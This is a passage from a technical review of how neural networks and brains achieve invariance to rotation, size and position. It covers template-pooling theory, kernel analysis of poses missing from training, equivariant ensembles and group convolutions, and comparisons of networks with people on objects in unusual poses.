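Here ε is the error allowed in the measured difference between two objects, δ sets the chance of exceeding it, and c is a constant. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand objects to a million at most doubles the number of templates. However, no number of templates can separate objects that are rotations of each other, such as a printed 6 and 9.

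Invariance of this kind would make learning much easier. Anselmi and colleagues rendered cars and aeroplanes from three-dimensional models, all with the same position, size, lighting and orientation. A simple classifier that looked for the most similar training picture could then tell cars from aeroplanes after one example of each. They also calculated that if an object's position can vary within a window r times its own width and height, an invariant representation reduces the number of examples a simple classifier needs by a factor of about r², or 16 when r is 4.

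### What has to be built in

Anselmi and colleagues suggest that the brain could carry out these steps with the simple and complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described in the visual cortex. Each simple cell would store one view of a template and compute that view's dot product with the incoming image, and a complex cell would pool the results. Learning would need no labels. When a cup turns in someone's hand, its views appear in quick succession, so the brain could group them by connecting simple cells that fire close together in time to the same complex cell. *Unsupervised learning of clutter-resistant visual representations from natural videos* (2014) reports that in simulations, storing only a sample of each template's views was enough.

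In this theory, experience supplies the transformed templates, but the model has built-in dot products, pooling and a normalisation step that gives every picture the same average brightness and contrast. Anselmi and colleagues also allow that evolution may have supplied the basic invariances, with experience refining them. Their main practical support comes from HMAX, an earlier model of the visual cortex whose designers mostly built in its tolerance of position and size. Its success is therefore better evidence for pooling than for learning templates from experience.

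The theory also doesn't explain why people take longer to name an upside-down kettle than an upright one. A system that computes all its dot products at once needs no more time for the upside-down kettle.

### Why the proof does not cover depth rotation

The result is exact for in-plane rotation because the rotations form a closed circle, which the stored views of a template can cover completely. The template can be any image, even random noise.

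Changes of position and size do not form such a circle, since an object can always move farther or grow larger. The system can pool over only a limited range, and invariance holds as long as the object overlaps only with templates inside that range. Suppose the templates cover positions up to 100 pixels either side of the centre. If the object extends 40 pixels either side of its own centre and each template extends 10, the object can move 100 − 40 − 10 = 50 pixels before the signature might change. With smaller templates, the object could move farther.

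The central step of the proof fails for depth rotation. Replacing Tx · t with x · T⁻¹t requires an operation that acts on both pictures in the same way, and depth rotation does not, as the example of the turned mug showed. The changes in a mug's image as it turns are little help in predicting how a chair's image will change, but the changes in one face predict those in another well, because noses and ears come into view and disappear at about the same angles.

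For depth rotation, Anselmi and colleagues therefore claim only approximate invariance within a class of similar shapes. They divide the rotation into short ranges around a few key views of a template face and treat the change within each range as linear. Each range needs its own signature. The templates must change as the object does, and their dot products with the object must be high at the matching view and near zero elsewhere. Anselmi and colleagues only outline a proof and give no formula for the error.

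If networks stored and pooled templates in this way, invariance to depth rotation should transfer well between similar objects and poorly between different ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found roughly this pattern between classes. But Cooper and colleagues found little transfer to most depth rotations even from one aeroplane to another, so the networks they tested had probably not learned to do this.

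### Leaving out one pose of one digit

Perin and Deny tested whether ordinary training produces invariance that extends to a pose missing from the training data. They used in-plane rotation, for which templates would work best. From MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they made copies of each digit rotated to equally spaced angles. Nine of the ten digit classes appeared in training at every angle. The tenth, for example the fives, appeared at every angle except upright, and they then tested whether the networks could identify upright fives. They repeated the test with each digit class in turn as the one with the missing pose.

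The experimenters trained a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, an older design in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. With eight angles, 45 degrees apart, all three did nearly as well on new pictures in familiar combinations of digit and angle as on their training pictures, but much worse on the pose left out of training. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy improved gradually with more angles, and the networks succeeded once the angles were close enough together.

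A system with stored templates could have solved this task with eight angles. An upright five has nearly the same signature as the same five turned by 45 degrees, apart from small errors caused by redrawing the pixels, and the training set contained most of the other poses of those fives. The networks had the information they needed but did not use it this way.

### Treating a wide network as a kernel

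To explain the failure, Perin and Deny use a result about very wide networks, which have many units in each layer. The wider the network, the less each weight has to change to fit the training labels. In the limit of infinite width, the weights barely move from their random starting values. If many such networks start from different random weights, their average prediction matches that of a simpler method called kernel regression.

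A kernel k(x, x′) is a formula for how similar two pictures are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new picture x from its similarity to the training pictures x₁, x₂ and so on:

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + …

Training chooses the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on to make the predictions match the training labels. For a wide network, two pictures are similar if a small change to the weights that alters the output for one also alters the output for the other. The network's architecture determines this measure of similarity, the kernel, and training does not change it in the limit of infinite width.

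The next example uses two handwritten digits, one labelled +1 and the other −1, each shown at N angles. The Gram matrix is a table of the similarity between every pair of pictures, with the pictures ordered by angle and alternating between the two digits. A multilayer perceptron's kernel measures this similarity, and for equally bright pictures it depends only on their dot product. Rotating both pictures by the same angle leaves the dot product unchanged, so the similarity between two poses of one digit depends only on the angle between them.

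If the two digits' poses are also evenly interleaved, each row of the table is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. Such a table is circulant. With two poses of each digit, it looks like this:

```
1  d  s  d
d  1  d  s
s  d  1  d
d  s  d  1
```

Here s is the similarity between the two poses of the same digit, and d is the similarity between pictures of different digits.

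### The error formula

Circulant tables are easy to analyse with the Fourier transform, which expresses any list of numbers around a ring as a sum of waves. The slowest wave is constant and the fastest alternates at every step. Multiplying a wave by a circulant table only scales it, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. In the small table, λ is 1 + 2d + s for the constant wave, 1 − s for each of the two waves in between, and 1 − 2d + s for the alternating wave, which is identical to the labels +1, −1, +1, −1.

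Suppose the label of one picture is missing and should be +1. Call the error ε, so that kernel regression predicts 1 − ε. Of all possible values for the missing label, kernel regression chooses the one that gives the whole list of labels the lowest cost, where the cost of each wave is its squared size divided by its λ. The true labels contain only the alternating wave, whereas an error at a single point is an equal mixture of all the waves. The part of the cost that depends on ε is therefore

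ε² × average(1/λ) − 2ε/λ(alternating),

which is lowest when

ε = [1/λ(alternating)] / average(1/λ).

The prediction has the correct sign when ε is less than 1. If s and d are both 0.5, the four values of λ are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their inverses are 0.4, 2, 2 and 2, which average 1.6, so ε is 2/1.6 = 1.25 and the prediction has the wrong sign.

| Similarity within a digit (s) | Similarity between digits (d) | Error (ε) | Prediction (should be +1) |
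|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

In the first row, the missing picture is equally similar to all three others, two of which have the opposite label, so the prediction is wrong. The prediction becomes correct when the digits are less alike, as in the second row, or when the two poses of each digit are more alike, as in the third row. Poses are more alike when their angles are closer together. Perin and Deny therefore explain success by how far apart the classes are and how densely the pictures fill each orbit.

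The formula also shows that kernel regression does not learn from the other digit that rotation leaves a digit's identity unchanged. The other digit appears at every angle, but the method uses its pictures only as examples with the opposite label. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4, so a method that relies on similarity can easily misclassify it.

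### How well the formula describes real networks

Real digits do not fit this arrangement neatly, because the poses of a 4 do not fall evenly between those of a 7. Perin and Deny therefore averaged the entries along each diagonal of the table to make it circulant, though they acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance. For pairs of digits, the formula still closely matched the exact calculation for infinitely wide perceptrons and roughly matched trained networks of ordinary width.

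They then extended the formula to all ten classes, with 13 handwritten examples of each, by averaging over pairs of digits. The accuracy it predicted rose with the number of angles much as a trained perceptron's did. Neither showed a sudden jump that would suggest the discovery of a general rule. The formula also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that networks are less invariant for rare characters, since those characters appeared at fewer angles.

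The formula also applies to convolutional networks, and it shows why pooling matters. Perin and Deny shifted digits sideways and left out one position. A network whose last layer had a separate weight for each position did poorly, even though convolution is equivariant to shifts. A network that averaged each filter's output over all positions made no errors. Its kernel has the same value for all shifted copies of a digit, so some values of λ are zero, the average of 1/λ is infinite, and ε is zero. The stored-template mechanism is built into this network's architecture. The copies of a filter at different positions are the templates, and the averaging is the pooling.

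Averaging over positions does not guarantee this for rotation. The network's errors on a missing rotation were very low but not zero, and the formula matched them less well. Perin and Deny suspect that rotated copies of a digit share local features, which the averaging picks up. When they changed the network so that its filters no longer overlapped, it failed on some pairs of digits.

The theory's most important assumption is that the kernel stays fixed. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training, especially in the first few passes, and Perin and Deny accept that such networks might sometimes learn symmetries. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) studies kernels that change, on tasks that combine two elements of a group into a third. Symmetry in the training data was enough to predict whether these kernels generalised,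 and training sets of the same size could give extremely different results. Learning new features therefore does not guarantee that a system learns a symmetry.

Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that Perin and Deny's conclusion is too strong for ordinary networks. When Cooper and colleagues increased the number of fully seen aeroplanes, their networks got better at recognising the others at new in-plane rotations, even though the others' orbits had not become denser. The fixed-kernel theory does not readily explain this improvement.

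### When every object appears in every pose

The results are better with full augmentation, in which every training picture appears in every rotation. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) studied ensembles, which average the predictions of networks that start from different random weights. They proved that with full augmentation, an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant. This holds at every stage of training and for any input, including pictures unlike any in the training set, although the individual networks are generally not equivariant.

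For perceptrons and in-plane rotation, the proof follows from the kernel formula. Rotating the new picture by T changes the prediction to

f(Tx) = a₁k(Tx, x₁) + a₂k(Tx, x₂) + … = a₁k(x, T⁻¹x₁) + a₂k(x, T⁻¹x₂) + …

With full augmentation, the rotated training pictures T⁻¹x₁, T⁻¹x₂, … are also in the training set, with the same labels as the originals. Training also gives them the same coefficients, so the sum for f(Tx) contains the same terms as the sum for f(x) in a different order, and f(Tx) = f(x). This is the same as the template argument, with the training pictures as templates and the weighted sum as pooling. In Perin and Deny's experiment one orbit was incomplete, so the two sums no longer had the same terms.

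Gerken and Kessel tested the idea on real networks by training them on rotated pictures of clothes and showing them rotated handwritten digits. They counted how many of a digit's rotated copies, including the original, received the same label as the original. All the methods used roughly the same total number of weights.

| Method | Out of 4 rotations | Out of 8 | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation without an ensemble | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
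| Augmentation with an ensemble of 100 networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Rotation built into the architecture | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

Not counting the original picture, single networks trained with augmentation gave the same label to about 80 per cent of the rotated copies, and the ensemble did so for about 95 per cent. Even the architecture with built-in rotation was not fully consistent for 8 and 16 angles, because turning a picture by less than 90 degrees means estimating new pixel values. The test measures only consistency, since no clothing label is correct for a digit.

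The difference was larger in a physics task, where networks predicted the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins. On inputs unlike the training data, rotating the grid by quarter turns changed the average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks by about 0.8 per cent of a typical energy, compared with 82 per cent for individual networks.

In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2024) showed that an ensemble can learn equivariance even if its networks are not infinitely wide, and that rotating each training picture at random is enough. For any set of weights, the architecture must be able to represent a second set that responds to a picture as the first responds to its rotated copy. If both sets are equally likely at the start, augmented training keeps them equally likely, and their biases cancel when the networks' outputs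 are averaged.

To test this last condition, they trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on digits and showed them photographs in four orientations. Networks whose filters kept the same shape after a quarter turn gave the same label to an average of 3.89 of the four orientations, compared with 3.66 for networks whose filters did not. The small gap suggests that a modest violation of the condition does little harm, though the theory doesn't fully explain why.

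These guarantees apply to averages over many networks, but most applications use a single one. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, found that single networks trained on transformed data did not acquire the same kind of invariance as networks with tied weights, which reuse the same weights for every transformed copy. According to Perin and Deny's account of that work, the learned invariance may fail outside the training distribution. When Moskalev and colleagues penalised differences between a network's responses to transformed copies, its invariance became more like that of networks with tied weights, but it did worse at its main task. By contrast, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, show that augmentation combined with an extra penalty during training can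 make the trained model equivariant.

The findings are compatible because the biases of individual networks can cancel out in an average even though each network remains biased. But even the guarantee for ensembles covers only transformations that a program can apply to any picture, so it does not cover rotation in depth.

### How both theories can be true

Anselmi and colleagues prove that a system is invariant if it stores complete orbits of its templates, or good samples of them, and pools the dot products for each template. Perin and Deny ask whether ordinary training will find such a mechanism, assuming a fixed kernel and training on class labels with part of one orbit missing. Even if a network could implement the pooling mechanism, training might never produce it.

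The two theories also assume different information. Class labels do not indicate which pictures are rotated copies of one another. Anselmi and colleagues' system gets that information from timing. Biscione and Bowers's same/different network got it from its training pairs, and could match rotated objects from new classes. Perin and Deny report that methods trained on pairs of transformed pictures can, to some extent, extend even three-dimensional rotation to classes absent from training. They suggest extending their theory to such methods to find out how far they can do this.

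## Networks with invariance built into the architecture

The template theory requires a complete set of rotated copies, which ordinary training on labels often fails to produce. A designer can instead build the copies into the network, as Cohen and Welling did with the group convolution, a layer that applies every filter at several angles. The network still learns its filters from data, but it doesn't have to learn each pattern again at every angle.

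### Four copies of one filter

For quarter turns, the layer makes four copies of each filter. The filter for vertical edges, with 1s in its left column and −1s in its right, gives these copies as it turns clockwise:

```
    0°           90°          180°         270°
1   0  -1     1   1   1    -1   0   1   -1  -1  -1
1   0  -1     0   0   0    -1   0   1    0   0   0
1   0  -1    -1  -1  -1    -1   0   1    1   1   1
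```

All four copies share the same nine weights, so training changes them together. The layer slides each copy across the image and produces four response maps, one for each angle. Most networks then set negative responses to zero.

Suppose the left half of the image is bright and the right half is dark. The 0° copy gives a line of 3s along the edge, and the other three maps contain only zeros. A clockwise quarter turn puts the bright half on top. The 90° copy then gives the line of 3s, and the other maps contain only zeros. The line has turned with the image and moved from the first map to the second. The layer is therefore equivariant, and T′ turns every map and moves it one place along, with the fourth map moving to first place.

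The network pools twice to make its output invariant. It first keeps the largest of the four responses at each position, which leaves one map that rotates with the image. It then takes the average or the largest value over all positions. In this example, the largest value is 3 for all four orientations of the image.

The general formula differs only slightly from that of ordinary convolution. If f is the image and ψ the filter, an ordinary convolution computes Σ f(y)ψ(y − x) at position x, adding over all pixels y. A group convolution replaces the shift x with g, which combines a shift and a quarter turn:

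response(g) = Σ f(y)ψ(g⁻¹y).

When the image rotates by u, the response at g moves to ug with its value unchanged, as in the template argument.

Each filter in a deeper layer receives four maps, so it has four slices of weights. To rotate the filter, the program turns every slice and moves it one place along. A filter that has learned to detect a corner, where a horizontal edge meets a vertical one, can then find that corner at all four orientations. It could not find the corner if the first layer had pooled over angles, because the maps would no longer show which way each edge ran.

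Cohen and Welling tested how much accuracy a network loses by pooling over angles too early, using handwritten digits rotated at random. The error rate was 5.03 per cent for an ordinary network, 3.21 per cent for one that pooled over angles after every layer, and 2.28 per cent for one that pooled only at the end. All three were trained on rotated digits, so the built-in symmetry helped even when the training images already contained the transformation.

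### How training can undo built-in invariance

Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) showed in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* that a small mismatch in image size can break the symmetry. Many layers shrink the image by moving their window two pixels at a time. On a map five pixels wide, a window two pixels wide covers the first four columns and skips the last. If the image turns, the window skips a different part of the object. For a map of width i, a window of width k and a step of s, the layer treats all four orientations alike only if i − k is divisible by s. In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell a 32-pixel-wide image from a copy rotated by a quarter turn, but the same design could not do this with a 33-pixel-wide image.

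The mismatch matters because training can exploit it. Edixhoven and colleagues trained networks on photographs in their usual orientation, then tested them on the same kind of photographs rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

| Photographs | Network | Accuracy, usual orientation | Average accuracy over four orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Group convolution, sizes mismatched | 94.8% | 79.2% |
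| CIFAR-10 | Group convolution, exact | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet | Group convolution, sizes mismatched | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet | Group convolution, exact | 72.6% | 72.6% |

The exact networks recognised rotated photographs as accurately as upright ones without training on any rotated copies. Their invariance extends to unfamiliar objects, because the architecture guarantees the same output for any picture in all four orientations. The mismatched networks became less equivariant during training, and on ImageNet the equivariance error in their last stage rose above its value at the random starting weights. Bouchacourt and colleagues similarly found that training on photographs lowered tolerance of in-plane rotation. Orientation helps to identify objects that are usually upright, so networks tend to learn to use it where the architecture allows.

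### Angles between the quarter turns

The guarantee holds only for quarter turns. Rotating an image by 45 degrees, for example, requires estimating new pixel values, and none of the four filter copies matches that angle.

The networks in *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) apply copies of each filter at several angles. The filters are built from patterns that a formula can rotate by any angle. On rotated digits, accuracy rose with the number of filter angles up to about 12 to 16, then levelled off. Going from two angles to four usually improved accuracy more than doubling the number of training images.

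In another test, a network with 16 filter angles, trained on 12,000 upright digits, recognised other digits fairly well at every angle, which an ordinary network could not do. Adding rotated digits to the training set greatly reduced the ordinary network's average error but increased its error on digits close to upright. The network with 16 angles did not have this problem.

*Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration* (2023) gives a mathematical bound on the error at arbitrary angles. The bound shrinks as the designer builds in more angles. *SO(2) and O(2) Equivariance in Image Recognition with Bessel-Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes one of the designs that cover every angle at once, but notes that the pixel grid still causes small errors at angles other than quarter turns.

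### Size and position

Scale-equivariant networks apply each filter either at several sizes or to several resized copies of the picture. The ten-crop network took the second approach with Korean letters. Pooling over the sizes gives approximate invariance, but only within a limited range of sizes, as with stored templates.

*Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (2023) tested a scale-equivariant network on outlining tumours in three-dimensional brain scans. The score measured how well the outline overlapped with the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. The scale-equivariant network averaged 0.88 without augmentation, while an ordinary network averaged 0.85 with augmentation. When both used augmentation, the scale-equivariant network did better at every size tested, from 0.7 to 1.0 times the original. The gap is small compared with the spread of scores, which was about 0.1.

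Many ordinary networks include a similar step for position, called global average pooling. After the last convolution, it replaces each response map with its average. Moving an object within the frame moves the responses but leaves their average nearly unchanged. This averaging let one of Perin and Deny's networks recognise digits at a position missing from training. The step also discards the object's location, which a robot reaching for a mug would need.

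### Why depth rotation needs a different approach

A group convolution requires knowing where each pixel goes when the image is transformed. A single picture does not contain that information for depth rotation, as the example of the turned mug showed. A program also cannot make depth-rotated copies of a filter, because a filter is a flat pattern of weights with no hidden side to bring into view.

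One workaround uses an encoder network to turn a photograph into a three-dimensional grid of numbers, which serves as an internal, or latent, representation. The program rotates this grid with the formula for rotating a solid object, and a decoder network draws a picture from the result. Training uses pairs of photographs of the same object, with a known rotation between them, and adjusts both networks until the picture matches the second photograph. Researchers have also used a rotatable latent space to model mental rotation.

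Only the rotation of the grid is built in. The encoder has to learn from the pairs of views how to fill the grid, and can still fill it incorrectly for unfamiliar kinds of object.

### Invariance in untrained networks

Some tolerance of viewpoint can exist before any training, even in a network not designed for it. Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave 20 copies of AlexNet different random weights and examined the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. They used 200 pictures of each of nine kinds of object, mostly furniture, made from computer models. They balanced brightness, contrast, size and position across the classes so that these could not identify an object.

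A unit counted as selective for a class if it responded significantly more strongly to that class than to the others. On average, 565 units in each network were selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. The other six classes averaged 32 units each. The three classes with many units had simpler shapes, and the untrained network's responses already grouped pictures of them together.

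Cheon and colleagues then turned the objects about a vertical axis, in 13 steps from 90 degrees on one side to 90 degrees on the other. The units that preferred toilets did so over a total range of about 105 degrees, which included a turn of 45 degrees but not one of 90. The pictures themselves remained similar pixel by pixel over a narrower range.

Most selective units preferred a particular view, but a smaller number responded about equally to all views within 60 degrees of the front. These units received inputs of similar strength from units in the previous layer that preferred different views. This resembles pooling over templates, except that the balanced inputs arise by chance, because with so many random connections a few units will have them.

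The experimenters also trained a simple classifier to decide from the units' responses whether a picture showed, for example, a toilet. When it used only the evenly responding units, the classifier did as well after training on front views alone as after training on many views. Using every unit in the layer did not improve its performance. The classifier needed labelled pictures, but neither it nor the network had to be trained on rotated ones.

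This contradicts the claim that all invariance comes from transformed training images, but only for a mild form of invariance. The experimenters found the selective units using pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, which favoured units with some tolerance to rotation. The main test of the range of tolerance reused the same 200 objects per class, though the classifier's pictures showed new objects. Detecting a kind of object with a distinctive outline, as the task required, is also much easier than telling one aeroplane from 49 others.

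Biscione and Bowers found little adjusted invariance in untrained networks, but they compared activity across a whole layer. A layer that is not invariant overall can still contain a small set of useful units, and the toilet-selective units in Cheon and colleagues' study made up about 1.3 per cent of their layer. Cheon and colleagues expect similar results for position, size and in-plane rotation, but they tested only viewpoint in that study.

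### Built-in symmetry compared with augmentation

Built-in symmetry most clearly outperforms augmentation when a network trains from scratch on a small collection of photographs. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built symmetry under quarter turns into ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and compared it with the ordinary version on nine collections of 3,300 to 262,000 images. The symmetric version was 10.3 percentage points more accurate on average, with a sixth as many weights. Adding quarter turns to the ordinary network's training images lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points.

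The advantage shrank as the collections grew. Where N is the number of training images, the fitted line was

gain in percentage points = 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N.

This predicts a gain of about 14 points with 10,000 images, 4 points with 100,000, and none at about 267,000. When both versions were first trained on ImageNet, the ordinary one scored 2.8 points higher.

These figures measure accuracy on photographs in their usual orientation, not invariance. Hölzl and colleagues also checked how often the network's answer stayed the same after a quarter turn. They measured equivariance by how much of the change in the network's features a single linear rule could predict.

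| Network | Answers unchanged by a quarter turn | Feature change predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 28% |
| Ordinary with augmentation | 90% | 37% |
| Built-in quarter turns | 69% | 96% |

The most accurate network was hardly more invariant than the ordinary one. Its features were equivariant, but its final classifier could weight each orientation differently and so use the upright pose as a clue. A version with a fully invariant output was 5 points less accurate, though still more accurate than the ordinary network. Augmentation produced mostly invariant answers without making the features as equivariant.

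The benefit was largest for photographs of aircraft, at 28 points, and only 2 points for microscope images of tissue, which have no natural way up. So the benefit also did not depend on whether the images lacked an upright pose. Perhaps this is because edges and corners occur at many angles even in a photograph of an upright object, so a network that shares filters across angles has less to learn.

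Two other image studies from 2026, which used larger datasets, also found an advantage for built-in symmetry. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) used a 100-class version of ImageNet. Augmenting the training images with rotations through the full circle lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on unrotated pictures from 88.0 to 86.5 per cent, and its accuracy still varied between quarter turns. The equivariant version's accuracy stayed between 88.4 and 88.6 per cent at every level of augmentation.

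On the full ImageNet dataset, *REViT* (2026) reports 79.3 per cent accuracy for an equivariant transformer and 72.1 per cent for an ordinary vision transformer trained with rotations and flips. ImageNet has over a million images, so this result seems to conflict with the break-even point of 267,000. But the equivariant transformer also contained convolutions, which the ordinary one lacked, so the symmetry may account for only part of the difference.

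Augmentation works better if the network is also given rotated copies at test time. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that a model augmented only during training fell short of a target level of performance that an equivariant model reached. When the augmented model averaged its outputs over all rotated copies of each test input, it matched the equivariant one. The equivariant model pooled only at the output, so the result does not extend to group convolutions, which track orientation in every layer.

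With three-dimensional data, a designer can build in rotation about any axis, because a formula gives the new position of every point. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how simulated solid objects would move and collide. With little data, the equivariant transformer did much better than an ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap, but only when the ordinary transformer was trained on the data thousands of times over.

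Brehmer and colleagues then gave both designs practically unlimited data and varied the amount of computation, C, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The lowest error each could reach followed these formulas:

ordinary: 1.03/C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236.

The equivariant transformer's error was about half as large throughout. By these formulas, the ratio between the two errors falls from about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the exponents are too uncertain to show whether the gap would eventually close. The comparison also counts theoretical operations, and training times for the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten.

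Augmentation worked much better here than in the photograph experiments, probably because the physics task is the same in every orientation. What a network learns from rotated scenes is useful in the physics test, whereas learning about upside-down dogs uses some of the network's capacity and helps little in a test on upright photographs.

Without augmentation, ordinary networks can fail badly on rotated three-dimensional data. In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) trained networks to label the parts of objects made of points in space, such as the legs and seat of a chair. All the training objects faced the same way. A network built to handle only shifts in position had an overlap score of 85 out of 100 on objects facing that way and 32 on randomly turned ones. A network built to handle rotation as well scored 84 on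 both. Enlarging the first network until it took about ten times as long to train did not help with turned objects. These networks were given the positions of the points, so they did not have to recover shape from a photograph.

According to *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), larger models, more data and better training methods increased learned equivariance more than adding a filter intended to improve it. However, equivariance was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on images unlike those in training. An exact group convolution does not have this weakness because its equivariance holds for every image.

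### What these networks can show about brains

Group convolutions prove that a visual system could recognise objects across in-plane rotations without having seen anything rotated, but not that the brain works this way. Neither exact invariance nor the template theory explains why people name upside-down objects more slowly. A brain could have equivariant features and still favour upright objects at a later stage. Hölzl and colleagues' most accurate network could do the same, but they did not compare it with human response times.

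Evolution could plausibly favour built-in symmetry because it gives an advantage with small collections of images, and an animal that needs fewer examples can recognise things sooner. But the comparison used labelled photographs, while an infant sees a continuous stream of changing views without labels. The break-even point of 267,000 images is therefore a poor guide to how much an infant would need to see.

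*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) reports that ordinary networks trained on photographs and their mirror images became close to group-convolutional networks for reflection. So if neuroscientists found sets of neurons in an adult brain that acted as rotated copies of one filter, the copies could have been present at birth or could have formed through experience. To find out which, they would need to study animals whose visual experience they had controlled from birth.

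## Familiar objects in unusual poses: people and large networks compared

Developers can train a network on so many photographs that unusual poses turn up by chance, rather than building symmetry into it. Some training sets now contain billions of pictures, presumably including a few of overturned buses and of bicycles lying on their sides. Everyday objects are the natural test of this approach. Tests with them measure trained invariance, because the networks were trained on pictures of many other buses and bicycles, and the people in the experiments have also seen many.

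### Early tests

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed computer models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, to test Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Each object belonged to a different ImageNet class. In ordinary views, the network named the objects correctly 83 per cent of the time, so it could recognise them in computer-generated images. In random poses, it named the median object correctly only 3 per cent of the time.

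That figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also varied the object's distance and its position in the frame. Most of the network's correct answers came when the object was close to the camera. In a separate test, the experimenters started from poses that the network recognised and changed one thing at a time. The smallest rotation that caused a mistake was typically only 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis.

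They also trained another network, AlexNet, on ImageNet and pictures of the 30 objects in difficult poses. Its median error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.8 to 89.2 per cent. Training on one object in many poses thus helped the network little in recognising another object of the same class, much as Cooper and colleagues later found for depth rotation. But one object per class may be too few, since Biscione and Bowers used at least five and their networks did recognise new objects.

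Two years earlier, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree*, had compared people and networks on the same pictures of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, which varied in position, size, in-plane rotation and depth rotation. People saw each picture for 25 milliseconds, then a blank for another 25 milliseconds, then a mask, a pattern of visual noise that interrupts further processing of the picture. People then pressed one of four keys to name the category.

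To find out which change caused the most difficulty, the experimenters held one kind fixed while the other three varied. Holding depth rotation fixed helped most, raising human accuracy by about 20 percentage points when the changes were largest and the backgrounds were natural scenes. Size was the next hardest, followed by in-plane rotation and then position. The order of difficulty was the same for the two networks, AlexNet and a 19-layer version of VGG.

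Monkey neurons showed a different order, tolerating large changes of size better than in-plane rotation. The background may explain the difference, since a shrunken object is harder to pick out from a busy scene than from a blank screen. The order also depends on the ranges the experimenters chose. Size changed by up to 60 per cent, but in-plane rotation stopped at 90 degrees, so no object was turned upside down.

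Both networks were more accurate than the people, but the comparison favoured the networks. The experimenters trained a classifier on each network's features using 1,200 pictures with the same kinds of change, while the people saw each picture only briefly. A companion study, *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016), used the same brief exposure. When objects varied little, shallow models could beat both people and deep networks. As the variation grew, a network needed more layers to match people, and the deepest network beat people even at the highest level of variation.

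### Larger training sets

By 2022, some networks had been trained on hundreds or thousands of times as many pictures as ImageNet contains. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks on 17 objects, including a jeep, a rocking chair and a hammerhead shark. Abbas and Deny turned each object in steps of 2 degrees and placed it on three backgrounds, which gave 27,540 pictures. They counted poses within 10 degrees of upright as usual and all others as unusual. They kept only objects that a standard ResNet-50 recognised reliably in the usual poses.

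Every network was less accurate on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. The drop differed little between convolutional networks and transformers, or between networks trained with and without labels.

The size of the training set mattered more. Networks trained on about a million pictures did worst, and those trained on 14 million did better. EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures as well as ImageNet, did best. A smaller EfficientNet with the same training did no better than many networks trained on 14 million pictures, so a network also has to be large enough to benefit from the extra data.

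SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not outperform EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on fewer. Augmentation may be part of the reason, because EfficientNet-L2's training included rotated and skewed copies of pictures, whereas SWAG's included only cropped and mirrored ones. The networks also differed in architecture and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

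The EfficientNets were very robust when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole picture, including the background, as the augmentation had done in training. They were less robust when only the object rotated in the picture plane and the background stayed upright. They were least robust to rotation in depth, which this kind of augmentation cannot produce.

All 38 networks did worst when an object was rotated by about 90 degrees in depth. People had a similar difficulty with bent-wire shapes seen from the side. The object's outline may explain both results, because a quarter turn usually changes it more than a half turn does.

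Weaker networks recognised a rotated object better when the background stayed upright, while the best networks did better when the background turned with the object. Replacing the background with plain grey hurt most networks but helped the best ones. Some of the weaker networks' apparent tolerance of rotation therefore came from recognising the surroundings, such as a road behind a truck.

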